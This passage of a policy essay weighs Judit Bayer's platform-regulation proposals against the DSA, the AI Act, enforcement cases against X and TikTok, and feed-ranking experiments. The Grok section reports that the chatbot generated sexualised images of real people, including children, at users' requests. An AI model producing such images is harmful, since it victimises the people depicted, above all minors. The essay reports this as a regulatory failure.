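Under notice-and-notice on the British model, the post would stay up while the company waited for the magazine's answer. If the magazine refused to remove it and gave its name and address, the post would remain up and the supporters would have to sue. This works well for a magazine with an office and a lawyer, but less well for an anonymous satirist. Under Bayer's exception for manifestly illegal posts, a moderator who mistook the parody for real hate speech could also remove it before the magazine received any notice.

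The DSA sets stricter requirements for complaints. The company must make it easy for people to explain why a post is illegal, identify its exact location, give a name and email address, and confirm that the complaint is honest. A complaint counts as giving the company knowledge of illegality only if a careful company could recognise the problem "without a detailed legal examination". Satire often needs such an examination, so the company can leave a doubtful post up with less fear of losing its exemption from liability, and receiving the same weak complaint 500 times should not change that.

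If the company removes or demotes the parody anyway, it must tell the magazine why and whether it used automated tools. The magazine has at least six months to appeal to the company for free, and the company may not let software alone decide the appeal. The magazine can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, for free or for a nominal fee. That body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, but it cannot force the company to restore the post. The magazine can sue at any stage. These rights also apply when the company relies on its own rules instead of the law, as may have happened to *Titanic* in 2018.

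If the company leaves the parody up, each supporter can also appeal and take the dispute to an outside body. Article 23 requires a platform to warn and then suspend people who frequently send manifestly unfounded complaints. The company must examine the conduct of the individual or organisation concerned, so the rule offers little protection against a large group of people who have each complained only once.

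The DSA is therefore better than notice-and-notice at correcting mistakes and protecting anonymous authors, but worse at keeping a doubtful post online during a dispute. The two could be combined by having the company ask the author for a reply before it decides any case that is not urgent, though the DSA does not require this.

In May 2022, while the DSA was still under negotiation, Bayer (2022) turned to such safeguards herself in *Procedural rights as safeguard for human rights in platform regulation*. She examined how both NetzDG and the DSA could treat users fairly when companies removed their posts. Users would need proper information, a way to complain and a chance to challenge the decision. She still objected that companies were acting as proxies for the state and had too much power over speech. In 2019 she had mainly wanted to keep companies from judging posts, but she now looked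 for ways to make their judgments fairer.

### What other laws did with the rest

The EU dealt with political advertising in a separate regulation, 2024/900, most of which took effect on 10 October 2025. Each political advertisement must have a label and a notice showing who paid for it, how much they paid and whether it targets particular people. Online targeting requires the person's explicit consent, and the regulation forbids profiling with sensitive data. It covers advertisements by political actors, as Bayer preferred, but also messages from anyone else that are likely and designed to influence a vote or legislation. Somebody therefore has to judge what a message is about, a difficulty Bayer had noticed.

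Google and Meta decided to leave the market instead. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped carrying political and social-issue advertisements there in October 2025. Both companies complained of legal uncertainty and practical difficulties. Bayer had not listed complete withdrawal among the drawbacks of labelling. The withdrawal ended paid political targeting on these services, at least officially, but it also deprived small organisations of the cheap reach she had valued for them. Parties and politicians who already have many followers can still reach them without paying, so newcomers probably lose more.

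The Digital Markets Act of 2022, a companion law on competition, requires only part of the interoperability Bayer proposed. The largest messaging services must let their users exchange messages with users of a competing service if that service asks for a connection. The duty began with text messages and files between two people, with group chats and calls to follow. It does not apply to social networks, so someone who leaves Facebook still cannot follow friends' posts there from a competing network.

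Bayer wanted to put her rules on consent and browser settings into the proposed e-Privacy Regulation. Member states and Parliament never agreed on it, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The withdrawal also weakens her defence of identity checks, which relied partly on the regulation. In November 2025 the Commission revived the idea of browser settings in a new proposal to simplify EU digital law.

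Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, partly matches her proposal to label bots. Developers of systems that talk directly to people must design them so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The duty starts on 2 August 2026, a date that the Commission's 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the law did not change. It applies to developers, not social networks, and does not cover fake accounts run by people. Realistic fakes also need a label, but the definition covers imitations of existing people, places or events, so an invented model such as Lil Miquela may fall outside it.

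In December 2025 the Court of Justice limited the hosting exemption in *Russmedia*. A false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace had used a woman's photographs and telephone number to offer sexual services. The Court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data and could not use the exemption to avoid liability under data protection law. Before publication, the marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. For this kind of material, the ruling brings back some of the screening and identity checks that the DSA had avoided.

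## What enforcement and research have shown, 2024 to December 2026

By November 2026 the European Commission had fined three companies under the DSA. The Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, a log of its action against very large online platforms and search engines, records a fine of €120 million for X in December 2025. Fines of €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress, both shopping sites, followed in 2026. The cases against social networks are more relevant to Bayer's proposals because they concern labels, advertisement archives and ranking. Most of them have reached only a preliminary finding, a provisional view that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

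### X's badge and advertisement archive

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and decided part of it two years later. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) reports that the Commission found X's paid blue badge deceived users and exposed them to scams such as impersonation. It also found X's advertisement archive too opaque and unreliable for researchers and campaign groups to use properly. The third breach concerned access to public data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer get the data independently, and X's application procedure put many obstacles in their way.

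X's badge is a useful test of Bayer's wish to have platforms check and label speakers, because X sold a label that looked like the result of such a check. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reported that the company has since changed the wording from "verified" to "premium". The new label is more accurate, but it still tells readers only that somebody has paid for the account, and the DSA does not require X to find out more.

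In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the other two breaches. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to make its advertisement archive faster and easier to search, add more information to it, and let outside software query it directly. X also promised to process researchers' applications more quickly, give them public data for free, and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically.

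The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the changes in X's plan partly adequate but the arrangements for auditing them too weak, so it judged the whole plan insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so it is too early to say whether researchers will get what they need. X also appealed against the fine in February 2026, and the appeal was still pending when the Commission accepted the plan.

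Bayer wanted the public to know who paid for political advertisements. The X case suggests that a legal duty to disclose achieves little until somebody checks that the disclosures are usable. But the decision did not address how X ranks posts, which was the more important part of her argument.

### TikTok's "For You" feed

The Commission has gone further on ranking in its case against TikTok. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding against the app's addictive design, including notifications and endless scrolling. On 6 November it issued another preliminary finding, about the recommender system behind the "For You" feed. Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network for recommending whatever holds users' attention (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

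The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feedback loop. If a teenager stops to watch a video about extreme dieting, the software records how long the video stayed on the screen and whether the teenager liked or shared it. It counts these reactions as interest and adds similar videos to the feed. Each time the teenager stops at one of them, the software gets another signal to show more. After hundreds of videos, the subject may fill much of the feed, although the teenager never asked for it.

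The signals are also ambiguous. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, points out that people share some videos to draw attention to a problem and save others to criticise them later. The software cannot easily tell these motives from a wish to see more.

TikTok has tools for breaking the loop, but the Commission considers them ineffective. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. TikTok also mixes other subjects into the feed, but this has too little effect. The Commission wants the company to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch, make the controls easier to reach, and test the system regularly.

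Investigators examined internal documents and about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They also found that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its risk assessments but had not analysed them properly. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

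If the Commission confirms its view, the case will support Bayer's claim that deleting illegal posts misses much of the harm. A single video about what someone eats in a day is harmless to most people, and a complaint about it would rightly fail. The proposed remedy also resembles her idea that users should choose the principles behind their feeds. However, the alleged harm is to users' mental health, so a finding about body image would not show that ranking also distorts political debate.

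### Grok and the limits of self-assessment

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok, the network's built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children, or put them in sexual positions. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Grok produced and X spread at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

X had published three of the yearly risk reports that the DSA requires, and by Vergnolle's account none of them assessed Grok. Companies may disagree about what belongs in these reports, because a chatbot like Grok could count as a separate service. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three versions was either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it.

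A longer report might not have helped much. X did consider the spread of child abuse images, but rated it a "low risk item" and judged its controls adequate. Vergnolle attributes this partly to a narrow view of child protection, focused on users' ages and minors' access to the network. X could misjudge Grok's risks too, even if it listed them, so much depends on whether auditors and the Commission challenge its ratings.

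The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems in January 2026. By early November, it had listed no preliminary finding in its log. Vergnolle's article summarises a forthcoming study, and the Commission may disagree with Vergnolle about what X had to assess.

Grok also weakens the contrast Bayer drew between social media companies and newspapers, because she assumed that the companies do not write what they carry. When a company's own chatbot makes an image at a user's request, the company supplies part of the content. The user still chooses the photograph and gives the instruction, but the case for immunity is clearly weaker than for a post that someone else wrote.

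### Experiments on ranking and political attitudes

Since Bayer's paper, researchers have gathered better evidence on whether ranking affects political attitudes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found a way to change people's feeds on X without the company's cooperation.

The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before they saw it. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

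The study lasted ten days, and the researchers left every feed unchanged for the first three. In each of two experiments, they then altered the feeds of a randomly chosen group, moving hostile posts far down in the first experiment (727 people) and adding hostile posts in the second (529 people). The other participants kept their usual feeds for comparison. All participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

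People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. The effects seem large for one week, but both intervals nearly include zero, and the researchers measured the effects only a day after the experiment ended. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but not in the final survey.

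The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. This supports one part of Bayer's premise, since the comparison groups could see the same kinds of posts and differed mainly in how prominent those posts were. The experiment does not show that X's own software makes hostility worse than a chronological feed would. The researchers suspect it does, because political posts attracted more reactions than other posts. But hostile political posts attracted no more reactions than moderate ones, so software that promotes popular posts would not necessarily rank them above other political posts.

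Earlier experiments also give reason for caution. Large studies on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found no evidence that a chronological feed changed polarisation or political attitudes. Experiments that showed people more material from the other side have sometimes reduced polarisation and sometimes increased it. These changes may have been too blunt, since a chronological feed removes some hostile posts but brings in others. Voters can also feel slightly warmer towards the other party without being better informed, and none of these studies measured the quality of public debate.

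The method would also be difficult to turn into law on Bayer's terms. It demotes posts for the attitudes they express, including support for undemocratic candidates, which is a political opinion. Bayer's neutrality rule would forbid a platform from ranking posts this way, even though the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The Commission's proposal to ignore viewing time avoids this problem because it applies to every video regardless of its message.

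The researchers found no significant change in how much time people spent on X or how often they reposted and liked. A larger study might detect a small drop, but the result suggests that a company could make its feed less hostile without losing many users.

### Is enforcement too slow?

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and issued its fifth preliminary finding against the company in November 2026. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complained that the Commission had still not made a final decision with consequences. The group noted that users remain exposed to the risks in the meantime, although the DSA allows the Commission to order interim measures where there is a danger of serious harm. In X's case, more than three years will have passed between the opening of proceedings and the deadline for its action plan, a period in which a social network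 can redesign its feed several times.

Fairness justifies part of the delay, because a company facing a very large fine should be able to see the evidence and answer it. Officials also said they had spent two and a half years developing their investigative methods, which they may be able to reuse. They acknowledged that other platforms push users into rabbit holes too. Yet the Commission has been investigating the same effect on Instagram since May 2024 without issuing a preliminary finding on it. It did issue one in July 2026 on the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook.

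The Commission can act faster when it chooses to. In April 2024 it told TikTok that it intended to impose interim measures over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the reward features within two days, and by early August the Commission had made the company's commitments legally binding. It accepted further commitments from TikTok in December 2025. The law has therefore changed some products without a fine, so counting only final penalties underestimates its effect. The criticism is stronger for ranking, because the Commission has not yet reached a final decision on it against any social network.

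### Is it censorship?

American officials have made the opposite complaint. President Donald Trump called the fine on X censorship, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others accused Europe of targeting American companies. A few weeks after the fine, the US State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, rejected the charge of censorship, according to Tech Digest's *EU fines X €120 million for violating Digital Services Act*.

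The charge is unconvincing as a description of the X decision. None of the decision's three grounds required X to remove a post, and two required it to make more information available. The claim that the law exists to punish American companies is also weak. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025), nearly half of the companies with designated services were non-American, including Chinese, European and Canadian ones. The two larger fines of 2026 both went to Chinese companies.

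Allen's concern that the duty to reduce systemic risks could suppress harmless material is more serious. Officials in the TikTok case stressed that they were not asking the company to remove anything, but they defined the harm by subject, as repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The easiest way for TikTok to satisfy them might be to demote all videos on these subjects, including those in which people describe recovering from an eating disorder. If hardly anyone saw their videos, these people would lose much of the benefit of publishing them.

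Companies must also consider freedom of expression when they reduce other risks. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the Board for Digital Services listed effects on that freedom among the recurring risks in its first annual report. A platform that demoted every sad video would therefore create one risk while reducing another. The law does not specify how to weigh the two, so the Commission has considerable discretion.

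Outsiders can see little of how the Commission uses this discretion. It had not published its decision against X when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released the text in January 2026. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, writes that the Commission generally presumes that the evidence it collects should stay confidential. The Commission has also kept its methods for testing TikTok secret so that companies cannot prepare for them. Trade secrets and some test methods deserve protection, but secrecy makes it harder to refute the suspicion that officials informally press companies to suppress lawful speech. Publishing a redacted decision promptly would have helped.

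### Bayer's reassessment in 2025

Bayer (2025) returned to the subject in *A nyilvános diskurzus jogi keretrendszerének átalakulása* ("The transformation of the legal framework of public discourse"), a summary of her dissertation for the doctorate of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. She observes that the EU deliberately did not create a separate category of liability for platforms in the DSA. Creating one had been her first recommendation in 2019, but she does not repeat it in the summary. She also notes that the DSA's definition of a platform does not include the selection of content. In her view, this leaves room to change that function radically in the future.

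Bayer's view of ranking has changed more. In 2019 she wanted the law to require neutrality between opinions. In the theses she argues that binding rules on how platforms select and rank content would be unworkable and disproportionate. She reasons that outsiders cannot prove the exact effect of a platform's intervention even when they know about it, and that nobody can be completely certain that a given measure caused a given social change. She did not treat such uncertainty as a reason against regulation in 2019.

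Complete certainty is also a very demanding standard. Piccardi and colleagues could not measure an effect on society as a whole, but they connected a specific change in ranking to a change in attitudes. Companies can run much larger comparisons. Martin mentions an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which described a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok had not given this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If researchers obtain such data under the DSA, they may be able to measure some effects that Bayer considers unprovable.

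In the same theses, Bayer says the state may legitimately intervene in the criteria platforms use to select content. She objects that the selection is opaque and follows the companies' financial interests instead of any professional ethics. The two positions are compatible if intervention means requiring companies to explain their criteria, assess the risks and negotiate changes with a regulator, which is roughly how she describes the DSA. They are harder to reconcile when a regulator tells a company which signals to use. The Commission's demand that TikTok stop relying on viewing time comes close to a binding rule on ranking. In September 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying only on users' reactions when they recommend content to children. Its officials evidently think at least a narrow rule of this kind is workable.

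Bayer still sees some role for neutrality. She suggests that the Digital Markets Act, which requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking of products and services, could be read as requiring neutral selection. But the Act does not define the discrimination it forbids, and applying the ban to social media posts would raise difficult constitutional questions, which she thinks both EU laws are meant to avoid.

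The theses also shift the emphasis from speakers to their audience. Bayer argues that almost anyone in a democracy can now publish an opinion, but platforms decide what reaches other people. She therefore gives more weight to the public's right to reliable and varied information. The harm to any one user is usually too small and hard to trace for a lawsuit, though it may be serious across a whole population. Complaints after the event cannot deal with such harm, so she wants the state to make companies manage risks in advance. In 2022 she was looking instead for fairer ways to decide complaints about individual posts.

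This idea draws on her earlier proposals for diverse feeds and trustworthy sources, and it explains better than the comparison with newspapers why a lawful feed might still need regulation. It also gives officials a broader reason to intervene. Someone has to decide what information the audience is missing, whereas a speaker can usually identify a removed post. Bayer entrusts much of this work to regulators and acknowledges that their independence in practice still needs attention. She adds that the DSA's success will depend on regulators' capacity, the Commission's ability to perform its central role and geopolitical pressure.
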